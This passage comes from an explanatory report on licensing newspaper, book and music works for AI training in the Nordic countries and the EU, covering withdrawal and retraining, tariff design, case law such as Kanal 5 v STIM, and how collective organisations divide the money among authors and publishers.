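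So retraining can work, at least for a small model that nobody outside the project is using yet. Training the base model from scratch took about 50,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the processors most developers use for AI). About 150 GPUs running day and night could do that in two weeks, the same as Spain's ten working days. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $100,000.

Retraining the model to remove a single article would be absurdly expensive. Mímir's newspaper collection had about 47 million documents. If the licensed collection is of similar size, the library pays roughly one krone, or ten cents, per document each year. Retraining would cost about a million times as much, and the model might need retraining again the following week if another author withdrew.

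A frontier model can take months to train on many thousands of processors, so a developer could not meet the Spanish deadline by retraining. The developer would have to rely on filters or unlearning, or take the model off the market.

It is more practical to collect withdrawals and apply them all in the next training run. The following timeline uses invented dates to show how this could work in Norway, assuming the library processes withdrawals together with the quarterly deletion list.

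| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The library releases a model trained on a certain article |
| 1 February | The author withdraws the article |
| 15 February | Spain's deadline of ten working days would expire |
| 31 March | The library deletes the article from its collection |
| 1 June | The library starts training a new model without the article |
| 1 September | The library releases the new model |

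The author waits seven months for a model trained without the article, and the January model stays available after that. If the next training run started on 1 March instead, the article would still be in the collection. The author could object that the withdrawal applies to all future training, even if the library has not yet updated its collection. The agreement leaves the detailed procedure to the parties, who should settle this point before such a case arises.

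There is a bigger gap if the library builds its September model on the January one to save money. Nobody would train on the article again, but it would still influence the new model through the old one. An author who wants a model free of that influence needs rules about both which model the developer starts from and which texts it uses.

The library also has no practical way to recall a downloaded model. Its licence to users has no time limit, and the library can end it only if they break the terms.

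EU law may require more than the Norwegian rule. According to Bergstrøm, a user must stop using a withdrawn work within a reasonable period. If the model only learned some general facts about Norwegian from an article, the user has little left to stop using, and the Norwegian rule seems reasonable. If the model can reproduce the article, and other courts follow the Munich judges in treating such a model as a copy, releasing the model again after the withdrawal could be a new use of the work.

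### When the model reproduces an article

The Norwegian agreement allows the library to copy newspapers for training and to share the resulting models. It doesn't give anyone permission to reproduce the articles in a model's answers. The NB-License forbids users from intentionally recreating training material, makes them responsible for what they generate, and doesn't guarantee that the model is free of infringing material.

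This leaves accidental copying unlicensed. Suppose a Norwegian municipality uses one of the library's models in a chatbot. A resident asks about a 2019 landslide, and the answer contains three paragraphs from a local newspaper. Neither the resident nor the municipality meant to copy anything, but the municipality might be liable, as OpenAI was for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Kopinor's promise to cover claims protects only the library.

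The ban on intentional copying apparently prevents a Norwegian newspaper from testing the library's model for its articles, as GEMA tested ChatGPT for song lyrics, without breaking the terms of use, because the newspaper would be trying to recreate training material. Publishers are exempt from the ban on news services but not from the ban on copying. Research institutions can get the models for internal research without these terms, so they may be best placed to run such tests.

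As a compromise, a training licence could also cover short passages that a model reproduces by accident, provided that the developer tests for memorisation and filters the model's answers. The licence would still exclude deliberate copying and services that replace the original. This would be less intrusive than the unrestricted permission for chatbot answers that Wolters Kluwer warns about, though the parties would have to agree on how long a passage could be and how good the filter had to be.

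### What a frontier developer would need

A frontier developer could use some terms of Norway's agreement as they stand. It would not have to get copies of the newspapers from each publisher, because the library holds them and can supply them to a company that has permission. Other terms would have to change.

| Subject | Norway's agreement | What a frontier developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who may train | The library, and Norwegian universities for research | Permission for a company to train commercial models |
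| Works | Norwegian newspaper text, subject to the one-year rule | Many types of work and languages, perhaps including recent news |
| Non-members | Covered only if Patentstyret approves | Approval for each type of work before training starts |
| Earlier training | Not covered | A settlement of old claims, or clarity that they remain open |
| Models already released | Withdrawal does not affect them | A date for retiring them, and a rule for models built on them |
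| Memorised text in answers | Not covered | Limited permission, with duties to test and filter |
| News services | Barred | A separate price for live access to articles |

Some of these changes would mostly take money and paperwork. Kopinor's member organisations have already given it mandates that cover training, supplying a model with documents to draw on, and entering works in prompts. Newspapers already sell recent news to AI developers, although it would cost more than old news.

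Earlier training is much harder to settle. *Tre prinsipper for KI* (2025), a joint statement by Kopinor and five other Nordic organisations, says that fair compensation includes payment for "any previous unauthorised use". A developer that accepted this would pay for training it may believe was lawful, and its payment could encourage claims elsewhere. An organisation that dropped the demand might face the same opposition from authors as the Spanish government did.

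Norway's agreement avoids the problem by excluding any earlier training of the models that the library builds on. The library can therefore start from a model like Mistral, whose training data is largely unknown. Yet in the same agreement, the parties complain that the technology giants have relied largely on unlawful use of protected works. This was probably a sensible compromise for a public library with a limited budget, but a frontier developer can't make it because the earlier training in dispute is its own.

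Withdrawal, however, might work better with a frontier developer than with the library, because a company that runs its models on its own servers can retire an old one for everybody at once. If it replaced its models every year, a withdrawn work would soon drop out of use, provided that the company trained each new model from scratch and didn't train it on the old model's answers. Those answers can carry over much of what the old model learned.

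## How the price is set

The parties to an extended collective licence negotiate its tariff, just as Norway's newspapers and its National Library negotiated their fixed fee of NOK 45 million for 2026.

Negotiators have few earlier AI deals to use as a comparison. Wolters Kluwer quotes a finding from the EU Council's 2025 questionnaire that collective licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU". Negotiators have much more experience with music on television, and Swedish broadcasters argued for many years over its price.

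### Negotiation, and what happens when it fails

The price depends largely on what each side can do without a deal. A developer can train on works whose rights nobody has reserved, buy licences directly from large publishers, or train abroad. The organisation can sue if it thinks the developer has infringed its members' rights, but it collects no fees in the meantime. Its main bargaining advantage is the non-members' works, because usually nobody else can license all of them at once.

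Axhamn agrees that extended licensing puts organisations in a strong bargaining position. A 2024 seminar presentation, *ECL as a solution for training of AI*, lists drawbacks for users, including a lack of transparency in negotiations and claims that Swedish organisations abused their dominance.

Agreeing on a fee can take years. TV4, a Swedish commercial channel, started in September 1990 but did not settle its fees with STIM, the Swedish music society, until 1 July 1997. Van Loon (1997), in *Settlement between TV4 and the Swedish Performing Rights Society (STIM)*, reports that the two sides had several legal disputes before they agreed to base the fee on TV4's advertising revenue, minus the cost of its broadcasting licence and its sales overheads. The deal applied retroactively from the channel's launch.

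If talks over an extended licence break down, the parties can try mediation, but a mediator cannot impose a price, and OpenAI declined to take part in Denmark. EU countries must also let organisations and users take disputes about proposed terms to a court or another independent body. This helps a user who wants a licence at a lower price, but is of little use to an organisation when the other side doesn't want a licence at all.

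Binding arbitration would settle the price. In the final-offer version that Denmark's expert group suggested for the press, the arbitrator has to choose one side's offer, which discourages extreme demands. If publishers ask for €10 million, a developer offers €2 million and the arbitrator thinks €5 million is fair, the developer wins because its offer is closer. The publishers would have won if they had asked for €7 million.

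### What the 2014 directive requires

Article 16 of *Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires collective management organisations and users to negotiate licences in good faith and give each other all necessary information. The organisation must base its terms on objective and non-discriminatory criteria and tell the user which criteria it used to set the tariff. When it has the information it needs, it must either offer a licence without undue delay or explain why it won't.

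The tariff must be reasonable in relation to the economic value of using the rights, given the nature and scope of the use, and to the economic value of the organisation's service, such as saving the user the trouble of finding thousands of rightsholders. Authors must also receive "appropriate remuneration".

These rules leave a lot of room for argument. Axhamn thinks the objectivity requirement probably prevents an organisation from charging significantly more than organisations in other EU countries do, but there are hardly any fees for AI training to compare. He also explains that an organisation normally has to disclose only the principles behind a tariff, not a detailed calculation for the individual user. A developer might learn that the price depends on revenue and the number of works without learning why the rate is 3% and not 1%.

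An organisation that licenses a new type of online service doesn't have to treat the terms as a precedent for other online services if the new type has been available in the EU for less than three years. This makes it less risky to give a start-up a cheap experimental licence. General chatbots probably no longer qualify, because ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022.

Article 17 requires users to report the information an organisation needs to collect and distribute the money. Axhamn notes that this may include which works they used and how much. The duty covers only reasonable and necessary information that the user already has, so a developer that kept poor records of its training data might have little to report. A licence should therefore require good records from the start.

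### Kanal 5 v STIM

TV4's settlement with STIM ran until the end of 2001, and by October 2004 the two were in dispute again. TV4 and another commercial channel, Kanal 5, complained to the Swedish Competition Authority. STIM charged them a percentage of their revenue, which varied with how much music they broadcast, while the public broadcaster SVT paid a lump sum agreed in advance. The authority declined to investigate, so the channels went to Sweden's Market Court, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

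STIM had an effective monopoly on music for Swedish television. EU competition law allows a monopoly but forbids abusing one, for instance by charging a price that is excessive relative to the value of the service. The Market Court asked whether it mattered that a channel's revenue can rise for reasons that have little to do with music, such as sports coverage, a better schedule or investment in technology.

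In *Kanal 5 and TV 4 v STIM* (2008), the European Court of Justice accepted revenue-based tariffs as a normal way to exploit copyright. A dominant organisation may base part of its fee on a channel's revenue if that part is broadly proportionate to the amount of protected music the channel broadcasts or is likely to broadcast. But the tariff may be an abuse if another method would identify the music and its audience more precisely without a disproportionate increase in costs.

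This last condition could matter a great deal for AI. A developer can count the words in its training files, so it could argue that a precise method already exists. The organisation could reply that counting words measures only the copying, not how much the works contribute to the answers that customers pay for. That contribution would be the closest equivalent to a television audience, but it is much harder to measure.

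The judges also considered SVT's lump sum. They said that charging public and commercial broadcasters differently is likely to be an abuse if they receive equivalent services and the difference puts one of them at a competitive disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify it objectively. They mentioned the tasks and funding of public broadcasters as a possible justification, and left the Swedish court to decide whether the channels and SVT competed.

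A similar complaint could arise in Norway. If Kopinor charged a commercial developer a share of its revenue for the same newspapers, the developer could object that the National Library pays only a lump sum and gives away models that compete with the developer's. Kopinor could reasonably answer that the library has a public task and earns nothing from its models, so a share of the revenue from them would pay the newspapers nothing.

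### Four ways to calculate an AI tariff

The parties could choose a lump sum, a price per work or word, a share of revenue, or a share of what the developer spends on computing. Organisations have long used the first three in some form, though rarely for AI, while a share of computing spending is only an idea.

| Basis | What the parties must measure | How a developer could reduce its bill |
|---|---|---|
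| Lump sum | Nothing after they sign, but they need a rough estimate of use to agree on a figure | Sign a long agreement while it is still small, or share the model with sister companies |
| Price per work or word | The works or words in the training data, and perhaps how often the developer trains on each | Pick long works if it pays per work, or train on machine-written paraphrases |
| Share of revenue | Revenue from the model, separate from the company's other income | Bundle the model with other products, or give it away to sell something else |
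| Share of computing spend | The cost of chips, electricity and rented servers for training | Record training as other research, or build on a model that someone else trained |

STIM already charges by use for free livestreams with music. Its *Prices and special terms for Streamed music to picture* lists a 2026 price of SEK 1.50 per hour of music consumed, with a minimum of SEK 498 a month. If 1,000 people each watch two hours of a concert, the organiser pays SEK 3,000. The parties estimate the hours from the amount of music and the number and average length of user sessions. An AI tariff could similarly charge per million words of training text or per generated song.

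A share of revenue is harder to apply to a product with many components. STIM's *Basic license for online music* handles this by counting only music-related income, which can be a reasonable estimate of how much the music contributes to the service. That works well enough for a website with a few songs. For an office program with an AI assistant, the parties would have to estimate how much of the subscription price is for the assistant, and then how much of the assistant's value comes from newspapers.

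A tariff based on computing spend could charge a developer before it has any customers, and even if it gives the model away. But computing spend bears little relation to the use of protected works, and the payments can be tiny. Training Mímir's base model would cost roughly $100,000, so a 5% share would be $5,000, a small fraction of what Norway's newspapers now get each year. Unless the tariff took account of the training data, a developer that trained entirely on its own text would also have to pay, which would be hard to defend under *Kanal 5*.

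One compromise is to multiply revenue by a royalty rate and by the licensed works' share of the training text. A developer that earns €100 million would owe €2 million if the rate were 10% and licensed works made up 20% of the text. This is close to the method the judges approved for television. However, a developer could halve its bill by doubling its training text with cheap machine-written material, while using the same licensed works.

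### When revenue grows tenfold

Suppose the same developer's revenue grows from €100 million to €1 billion in four years. The organisation could have agreed to a lump sum of €2 million a year, 2% of revenue, or a mixture of the two. All three would raise €2 million in the first year. These figures are invented, and they don't show which royalty would be best for society.

| Year | Developer's revenue | Lump sum | 2% of revenue | €1 million plus 1% of revenue |
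|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 million | €2 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| 2 | €200 million | €2 million | €4 million | €3 million |
| 3 | €500 million | €2 million | €10 million | €6 million |
| 4 | €1 billion | €2 million | €20 million | €11 million |
| Total | €1.8 billion | €8 million | €36 million | €22 million |

By the fourth year, the lump sum equals 0.2% of the developer's revenue, down from 2%. If the organisation had no costs and divided the money equally among 100,000 works, each work would earn €20 that year under the lump sum and €200 under the revenue share.

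The lump sum looks better for authors if the business fails. If revenue fell to €10 million, the developer would still owe €2 million, a fifth of its revenue, compared with €200,000 under the revenue share. Fixed fees are particularly heavy for small developers because they don't shrink with revenue.

Whether authors deserve the extra €18 million in year four depends on why the revenue grew. If the developer sold the same model to ten times as many customers, a revenue share seems fair. If it instead added ten times as much text from other sources and started selling a coding assistant, the licensed works' share of the training text would fall from 20% to about 2%. The compromise formula would then keep the fee at about €2 million, the same as the lump sum.

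### STIM's AI licence

STIM launched an AI licence in September 2025 that combines an upfront payment with later income. Simon Gozzi, who runs business development at STIM, told Euronews (2025) that AI companies pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares, and that artists also get an "upfront value" when a company trains on their works. The first licensee is Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, according to *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies.

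STIM's *License for AI services* gives the main terms but no rates. The licence covers training and lets the service's users generate music and distribute it, for instance on streaming services. Using the music in large advertising campaigns, television, radio or film requires a separate agreement. The first version also covers recording rights, which STIM does not normally license, for a selected catalogue.

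A company that retrains its model or trains it further needs a new licence from STIM. This requirement lets STIM revise the price as the technology changes, but it also gives developers a reason to update their models less often. It might suit a small music service, but a frontier developer that adjusts its models every few weeks would want a licence covering a period of time, or a price for updates agreed in advance.

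The company must also use a provider approved by STIM to analyse which works influenced each generated song and by how much. STIM's partner for this is the firm Sureel. CISAC describes the technology as neutral and third-party, but AInauten's *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI* reports that Warner Music Group has acquired Sureel. If so, a large music owner now controls a tool used to help determine how much it and other music owners earn.

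STIM's requirement may also affect what it can charge. If the analysis is accurate and cheap, a licensee could cite *Kanal 5* to argue that STIM should charge by measured influence instead of taking a flat share of revenue.

This is a small, voluntary collective licence, not an extended one. STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included* explains that the licence covers only rightsholders whom STIM has specifically consulted. On 31 May 2026 STIM (2026) announced that its members had voted for a separate category of AI rights, which STIM manages unless a member excludes it. Even when STIM manages these rights, it can license a work for AI only if the creator actively approves that work.

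STIM's licence tests a pricing structure, but it is a poor guide to what an extended licence would cost. STIM is selling a selected catalogue to start-ups that want to advertise that they operate legally. An extended licence would offer a far larger collection, including works by people who never gave permission, to companies that may think they can train for free.

### Charging for training, service and output

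The structure of STIM's licence follows principles that the five Nordic music societies published in April 2025. As TONO's *AI music requires collective licensing in three stages* (2025) explains, the societies want developers to pay for training a model, for offering it to the public and for the use of the music it generates. For example, if a company trained a model on licensed songs and sold subscriptions to it, the songwriters would get a training fee and part of the subscription income. If a subscriber then put a generated song on a streaming service, the songwriters would also get part of the streaming income.

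Whoever sets a training fee has to estimate what the model will earn, which nobody knows in advance. CISAC projects that generated music could bring in almost $17 billion a year by 2028. It represents authors who want a share of that money, so its figure should be treated with some caution, but even a much smaller market would make a one-off fee look cheap afterwards.

The legal reasoning is weaker. STIM argues that offering an AI service makes the works available to the public, and that their influence remains in the output in a new form. Copyright does not protect influence as such, so a generated song that borrows a general style but no recognisable melody or lyrics probably needs no permission, however much the model learned from other songs. Denmark's expert group wanted legislation to establish that offering an AI system makes its training works available, which suggests the law is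 not yet clear on this point.

The parties can still agree to such payments by contract. A developer that needs permission to train may agree to pay a share of its subscription income, just as a publisher may agree to pay an author royalties instead of an advance. But the organisation can insist on this only if the developer needs its permission for something. If the text and data mining exception covers the training and the output copies nothing, the developer can refuse to pay for either.

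In their *Position on licensing of generative AI* (2025), the societies also propose that a company that isn't fully open about its training data should be presumed to have used protected music. This would help them get reluctant developers to negotiate licences, but it would not show how much music a developer used, which must be known to set a proportionate tariff.

### Five to seven per cent of global turnover

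Axel Voss, the European Parliament's rapporteur on copyright and generative AI, suggested a flat fee of 5–7% of global turnover in the explanatory statement to his *Draft report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025). The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the fee as an immediate measure until the EU introduces a proper provision. Because developers would not negotiate the rate, the fee would be a levy rather than a tariff.

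The size of the fee depends on which turnover is counted as well as on the percentage charged. Suppose a developer has a global turnover of €10 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU. A fee of 5–7% of global turnover would be €500–700 million, or 25–35% of its EU turnover of €2 billion. If four other regions of the same size charged the same fee, the developer would owe 25–35% of its global turnover. A company that also sells phones or advertising would owe an even larger share of its AI revenue if the fee applied to its whole turnover.

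Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* notes that the fee attracted the most media attention, perhaps because Voss's actual recommendation on payment had little detail. Authors' groups were also cautious, calling the fee "bold but legally ambiguous" in their *Statement on the draft JURI report by MEP Axel Voss* (2025). The statement treats the fee as payment for past infringements.

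Parliament did not adopt it. Its resolution of 10 March 2026, which passed by 460 votes to 71 (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026), asks the Commission to examine whether developers could pay fairly for past use. Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, reports that members opposed giving developers a global training licence in return for a flat-rate payment.

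### Paying for uses the law already allows

A tariff can be unreasonable because it charges for the wrong things, even if the rate is low. In *Licensing works for AI*, published in September 2026 in the Nordic law journal *Lov & Data*, Viveca Still assesses the Nordic organisations' AI licences against the 2014 directive, particularly its duty to negotiate in good faith. She does not assess whether the law itself is good. She focuses on uses that an exception plainly covers, since she considers it clear that a company needs permission to include protected content in an AI's output.

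Her question has some force because Article 16 ties the tariff to the economic value of using the rights, and if the law allows a use for free, there are no rights to pay for. An organisation must also arguably tell customers which uses are free, as part of its duty to share necessary information. Szpunar's opinion, delivered a few weeks after her article, strengthens the objection for ordinary training on unreserved works, although the Court may not follow him.

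Suppose a firm copies 1,000 articles a year into an AI tool and the organisation charges €10 for each, a total of €10,000. If an exception covers 700 of them, the firm needs permission for only 300, worth €3,000. The organisation could fairly charge something extra for saving the firm the work of identifying those 300, because the price under Article 16 also depends on the value of the organisation's service. But it would struggle to justify an extra €7,000 for that work.

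According to Kopiosto's *Frequently asked questions about the AI extension*, the Finnish organisation added internal AI use to its existing copying licences for companies and public bodies from 1 January 2026. This was convenient for customers, who didn't have to do anything, but bundling makes it hard to tell how much of the fee is for AI, and how much of that is for uses that need permission.

The Nordic organisations do not appear to have published a reply to Still. Their best defence is probably that the exception's limits are uncertain and that a customer would rather buy one licence than check every article for a reservation. Broadcasters made much the same choice in the 1950s, but they needed permission for all the songs, while an AI user may not need it for all the articles.

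Libraries and researchers have a related complaint. In *Apply AI?*, written for the library campaign Knowledge Rights 21, Wyber (2026) warns that rightsholders could be paid three times for one work. Users would pay for ordinary access, AI companies would pay to offer services built on the work, and users would pay again to apply AI to material they can already read. Wyber reports that Swedish collective organisations told universities not to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise other people's works.

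Paying for one work several times can be fair. A songwriter earns money from both the radio station and the listener who buys the record, because each pays for a different use. Wyber's objection is strongest where a university already pays for access to an article and its researchers may legally analyse it by computer. A further fee for that analysis would be hard to reconcile with Article 16, however it was calculated.

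## How the money is divided

The organisation has to decide how much of a customer's payment each author gets. Schools never knew whose pages their teachers copied, so Nordic organisations learned to divide large sums without that information. An AI licence would leave the organisation with a similar problem, because a developer can know exactly which texts it trained on but not which of them made its model useful.

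Kopinor's distribution key is unusually well documented in public. *Fordeling av kollektivt vederlag* (Levin, Smith-Meyer and Wøllo, 2024), a handbook for Kopinor's 23 member organisations, covers more than forty years of agreements and disputes. Kopinor distributed about NOK 390 million in 2023.

### From the pool to the author

Kopinor pays rightsholders directly when usage data identify them. The Norwegian education directorate, for instance, reports the author and source of every text it reprints in a public exam. Three Danish groups that handle money for film and television producers also generally pay it out individually, according to Kulturministeriet's *Skema over de generelle fordelingspolitikker*.

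Photocopying leaves no record of which works were copied, so Kopinor's board uses surveys to separate Norwegian works from foreign ones and to distinguish types of material. The member organisations then negotiate over the money for Norwegian works. Authors' and publishers' organisations first settle how much each side gets, and then each side divides its own share. Kopinor's *Prosedyrer for fordeling av kollektivt vederlag* (2026) require a separate negotiation for each area of use and forbid the organisations to contest statistics that the board has approved. Under Kopinor's *Instruks for fordelingsnemndas arbeid* (2026), each round of negotiations should normally take no more than half a year.

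The table shows how NOK 1,000 from schools is divided, after administration costs. It combines the survey figures for 2025 in Kopinor's *Fordelingsgrunnlag* (2026) with the fixed shares that Levin and colleagues list.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Schools' payment (62% for copying from paper, 38% from digital sources) | NOK 1,000 |
| Foreign works (4.2% of the paper money, 19.6% of the digital money) | −100 |
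| Sámi works (1% of the Norwegian money) | −9 |
| Extra support for sheet music (4.5% of the Norwegian money) | −41 |
| Left for the negotiated keys | 850 |

The Sámi share began as a political decision in 1990, when the government set it at 0.75% of the school money. Kopinor and the Sámi organisation later agreed on 1%. Sheet music gets extra because it is especially vulnerable to copying.

Distribution keys then set each group's share. For newspaper articles that schools copy from paper, the newspaper publishers get NOK 30 of every 100, the journalists' union 50 and the editors' association 20. If Kopinor's members divided the National Library's NOK 45 million for AI training in the same way, publishers would get 13.5 million, journalists 22.5 million and editors 9 million. They may well have agreed on other shares, since a new area requires a new negotiation.

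At this point the money has not reached any author. The editors' association, for example, puts its share into a fund with its own board (Norsk Redaktørforening, *Forslag til Prinsipper for fordeling, fradrag og bruk av vederlag til rettighetshavere*, 2023). Composers' money also goes to a fund. A survey can show that teachers copied many newspaper articles, but not that they copied a particular journalist's article. Paying the profession as a whole is therefore reasonable, though it helps a journalist only if the association spends the money on something she can use.

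### How surveys steer the money

For decades, surveyors asked selected schools and offices to make an extra copy of everything they copied, usually for four weeks. A statistics firm then sorted the copies by source and content. Kopinor found it harder and harder to get its customers to take part, and since 2010 it has relied mostly on questionnaires. It still uses the old data, and gave its 2010 survey a weight of 40% when it divided the 2025 money for copying from paper in schools.

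A change of method can move money from one group to another. Kopinor can't tell from the questionnaires whether a text is a translation, so in 2022 it stopped calculating a separate share for translated works copied in schools and workplaces. Translators still get part of the money that goes to writers' organisations, but their part no longer depends on how much translated text people copy.

A group of rightsholders may get no extra money if nobody has measured how often its work is used. Around 1990 the Norwegian visual artists' association asked for more money because universities were turning printed pictures of artworks into slides. Kopinor's distribution board refused in January 1991 because no approved statistics showed how often this happened. Illustrators could easily have the same problem with a pool of AI licensing money.

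In the Norwegian record, copying from the internet is most like collecting AI training data. From 2010, surveyors sorted digital copies from schools by four types of publisher: media companies and other professional publishers, other businesses and organisations, public bodies, and private individuals. According to Levin and colleagues, the sorting was more or less arbitrary for up to half of the copies. Kopinor dropped the categories from 2021 and now sets aside 10% of the publishers' money from digital copying for publishers that none of its members represent.

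A 10% reserve is a tolerable rule of thumb for school handouts, but it would be far too small for a collection of web pages, where bloggers and forum users could easily make up most of the rightsholders.

### Disputes among Kopinor's members

If the organisations can't agree, a committee decides, and the losing side can take the case to an arbitration tribunal. Arbitrators have ruled on Kopinor money six times. The table includes three of their rulings and two of the committee's.

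| Date | Money in dispute | Claims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | Newspapers copied in schools, 1977–79 | Publishers wanted two-thirds; the journalists' union wanted 90% for authors | 30% to publishers |
| January 1988 | Books copied in schools, 1985 | Non-fiction writers wanted 90% for authors | Authors got 75% for fiction and general non-fiction, 50% for textbooks |
| September 2020 | Older books in the National Library's online collection | Publishers wanted half; authors wanted about three-quarters | Authors won |
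| February 2022 | Digital copying of sheet music in schools | Publishers wanted 55%; authors wanted 73% | Half each |
| November 2022 | Publishers' share for digital copying of the trade press in schools | A magazine association wanted 35%; the trade press association offered 1% at most | 10% to the magazine association |

In 1982 the newspapers argued that journalists lost no money from photocopying, because they were paid a salary either way, and that the journalists' collective agreement had transferred the copyright to the newspapers. The arbitrators held that the agreement did not cover photocopying. But they accepted that a salaried journalist had a weaker claim than a novelist living on royalties, so they gave newspaper publishers a somewhat larger share than the 25% that book publishers got for fiction.

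Later tribunals mainly considered how much publishers stood to lose from the copying and how much work they had put into the publication. This is why authors did so well in 2020. The books in the online collection were at least twenty years old and mostly out of print, so their publishers had little left to lose. Many of the books had been published by local history societies, sports clubs or the authors themselves, so no commercial publisher had worked on them.

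The same reasoning would give publishers a large share of an AI pool for current news, because a chatbot that summarises today's paper can draw subscribers away from it. They would get much less for old novels. But someone would have to show the losses. In the 2022 dispute over sheet music, the two sides disagreed about how digital technology had changed publishers' work, and the committee had too little evidence to settle the question, so it used the average split for 2018–2020. Negotiators for a first AI licence would have no earlier splits to average.

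### Newcomers

*Voldgiftsdom bibliotekvederlag* (2021), an arbitration ruling on Norwegian library money, describes how a new writers' union, Forfatterforbundet, sought a share. In February 2020 it demanded a seat on the board and a division of the money among five organisations by number of members. The four older organisations objected. In August a negotiating committee gave Forfatterforbundet 11% for 2019–2021 without explaining why. Within Kopinor, the same five organisations later agreed on a split that has given Forfatterforbundet 14.5% of the fiction writers' money since December 2022.

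Dividing the money among associations by number of members is simple, but it rewards recruitment. An association of bloggers could sign up 50,000 people who have each written very little, and then claim more than the novelists' association.

A group also has to be admitted to a licensing organisation before it can negotiate a share of the money. In January 2020, Konstnärsalliansen KFA, a Swedish artists' association, applied to join Bonus Copyright Access, which licenses copying in Swedish schools. Bonus turned it down in June. KFA sued for admission and damages, then replaced the demand for admission with a request for a declaration that it had been entitled to join. In *PMÖ 8753-22* (2023), Patent- och marknadsöverdomstolen, Sweden's appeal court for copyright cases, refused to consider that request, with one of three judges dissenting. Swedish law obliges an organisation to admit anyone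 who meets its conditions. The court agreed that a rejected applicant can sue, but thought KFA had chosen the wrong kind of claim.

The decision did not affect KFA's claim for damages. But three years after applying, KFA still had no ruling in the case on whether it had qualified. Programmers or forum users who wanted a say in an AI pool could lose several rounds of payments during a wait that long.

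### Publishers' shares in Belgium and Germany

The Norwegian disputes were about how large the publishers' share should be, while the courts in Belgium and Germany had to decide whether publishers could receive any share.

Belgium charged a levy on copying machines to compensate for copying that the law allowed without permission, and gave half the proceeds to publishers. Reprobel, which collected the levy, wanted €49.20 from Hewlett-Packard for each multifunction printer, and Hewlett-Packard went to court. In November 2015 the European Court of Justice ruled, in *Hewlett-Packard v Reprobel*, that a country could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation unless it required the publishers to let the authors benefit from it, at least indirectly.

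The company paying the levy, rather than an author, brought this case. A developer that opposes an AI levy could likewise challenge how an organisation divides it, even though the division doesn't affect what the developer owes.

In Germany, Martin Vogel, an author and copyright scholar, sued VG Wort, the organisation for writers and their publishers, which had been paying publishers up to half of the money from such levies. The German Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in April 2016. It held that VG Wort could pay only those whose rights it managed, and that publishers had no such rights of their own in this money. VG Wort then had to reclaim several years of payments from publishers, which is a good reason to settle the legal basis of a distribution key for AI money before paying anyone.

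Article 16 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member countries give a publisher part of the compensation if the author has transferred or licensed rights to it. Germany now reserves at least two-thirds for the author unless the collective management organisation sets another split.

Both cases concerned compensation for copying that needed no permission, whereas an extended licence covers copying that does. A publisher's contract with the author may have given it the right to grant that permission. The two judgments are therefore a bigger obstacle to an AI levy or a statutory licence than to an extended licence.

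### Creators and rightsholders

Copyright often belongs to a publisher, record label or film studio rather than to the person who created the work. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports on a paper that the law professor Elena Izyumenko posted on 16 October 2026. She starts from the European Parliament's claim in March that widespread copyright infringement by AI companies violates creators' fundamental rights. But the human right in the United Nations covenant on economic, social and cultural rights belongs to authors, whereas AI fees go to copyright holders. Stronger copyright may therefore bring in more money without giving creators any of it.

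Izyumenko also considers a general AI levy for culture, and a right to payment that creators would keep after selling their copyright. She finds weaknesses in both.

Nordic musicians are already in a dispute of this kind. In the Danish Artist Federation's *Nordic artists join forces*, two Danish unions accuse record labels of selling recordings for AI training without a mandate from the performers. The unions have told every label on the Danish market that they reserve their members' rights for generative AI and insist on negotiating them collectively.

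A collective key is one of the better answers to Izyumenko's objection. Norwegian journalists and editors share 70% of the newspaper money because their organisations negotiated it, whereas a freelancer who signed away all her rights might get nothing from a direct deal between her publisher and a developer. However, the key protects authors as a group. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people write to build a reputation or a following. A blanket licence can't give them credit, although it can pay them without tracing which texts a model used.

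### The Anthropic settlement

Like an extended collective licence, the $1.5 billion piracy settlement in Bartz v Anthropic requires finding and paying a very large number of people, although it is not itself a licence.

The list of works contains 482,460 books, so each would get about $3,100 before costs. For trade and university press books, the author and publisher each get half by default. For educational books, where contracts vary more, claimants state the split themselves. If the lawyers received the $375 million that Samuelson mentioned, about $2,330 per book would remain, and a novelist would get roughly $1,170. She would get $1,660 if her share were 71%, which is what Kopinor gives authors for fiction copied in schools.

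Rightsholders had until late March 2026 to file claims, and the court gave final approval in July. Payment depends on a valid claim and on the outcome of any appeals.

The Anthropic settlement is a poor model for the open web because it left out the works whose owners are hardest to find. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Many were duplicates, but the settlement also excluded books that lacked a standard book or retailer number or had not been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The owner of a registered book is easier to find because the book has a named claimant and usually a publisher with an address, but most blog posts have never been registered.

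### Equal shares or shares by volume

Each play of a song on the radio counts as one use, but AI training has no equivalent unit. Even if a developer runs every text through the model the same number of times, a short medical guideline may improve the model's answers more than a thousand match reports. An organisation has three broad options for dividing the money: pay the same amount for each work or to each author, pay by volume, or try to measure what each work contributed.

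Equal shares for every work are the easiest to calculate. They suit fields where works are fairly similar, such as pop music, but would be unfair to a novelist whose book earned the same as a restaurant review.

Norway has a precedent for dividing the money by volume. The National Library's online book agreement pays for making books available, so the organisations negotiated over the pages in the collection rather than the pages people read. The agreement now includes books from 2001–2005, which account for 15% of the pages. Kopinor priced those pages at 1.5 times the rate for older books, so 21% of the money goes to the 2001–2005 books (0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225, and 0.225 ÷ (0.85 + 0.225) ≈ 0.21).

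An AI key could use the same method, with a higher price per word for recent journalism or edited books. But paying by the word would reward length, so anyone could collect more by publishing machine-written filler. The organisations would also have to agree on the prices, which would raise most of the arguments in the table of disputes again.

### The Shapley value

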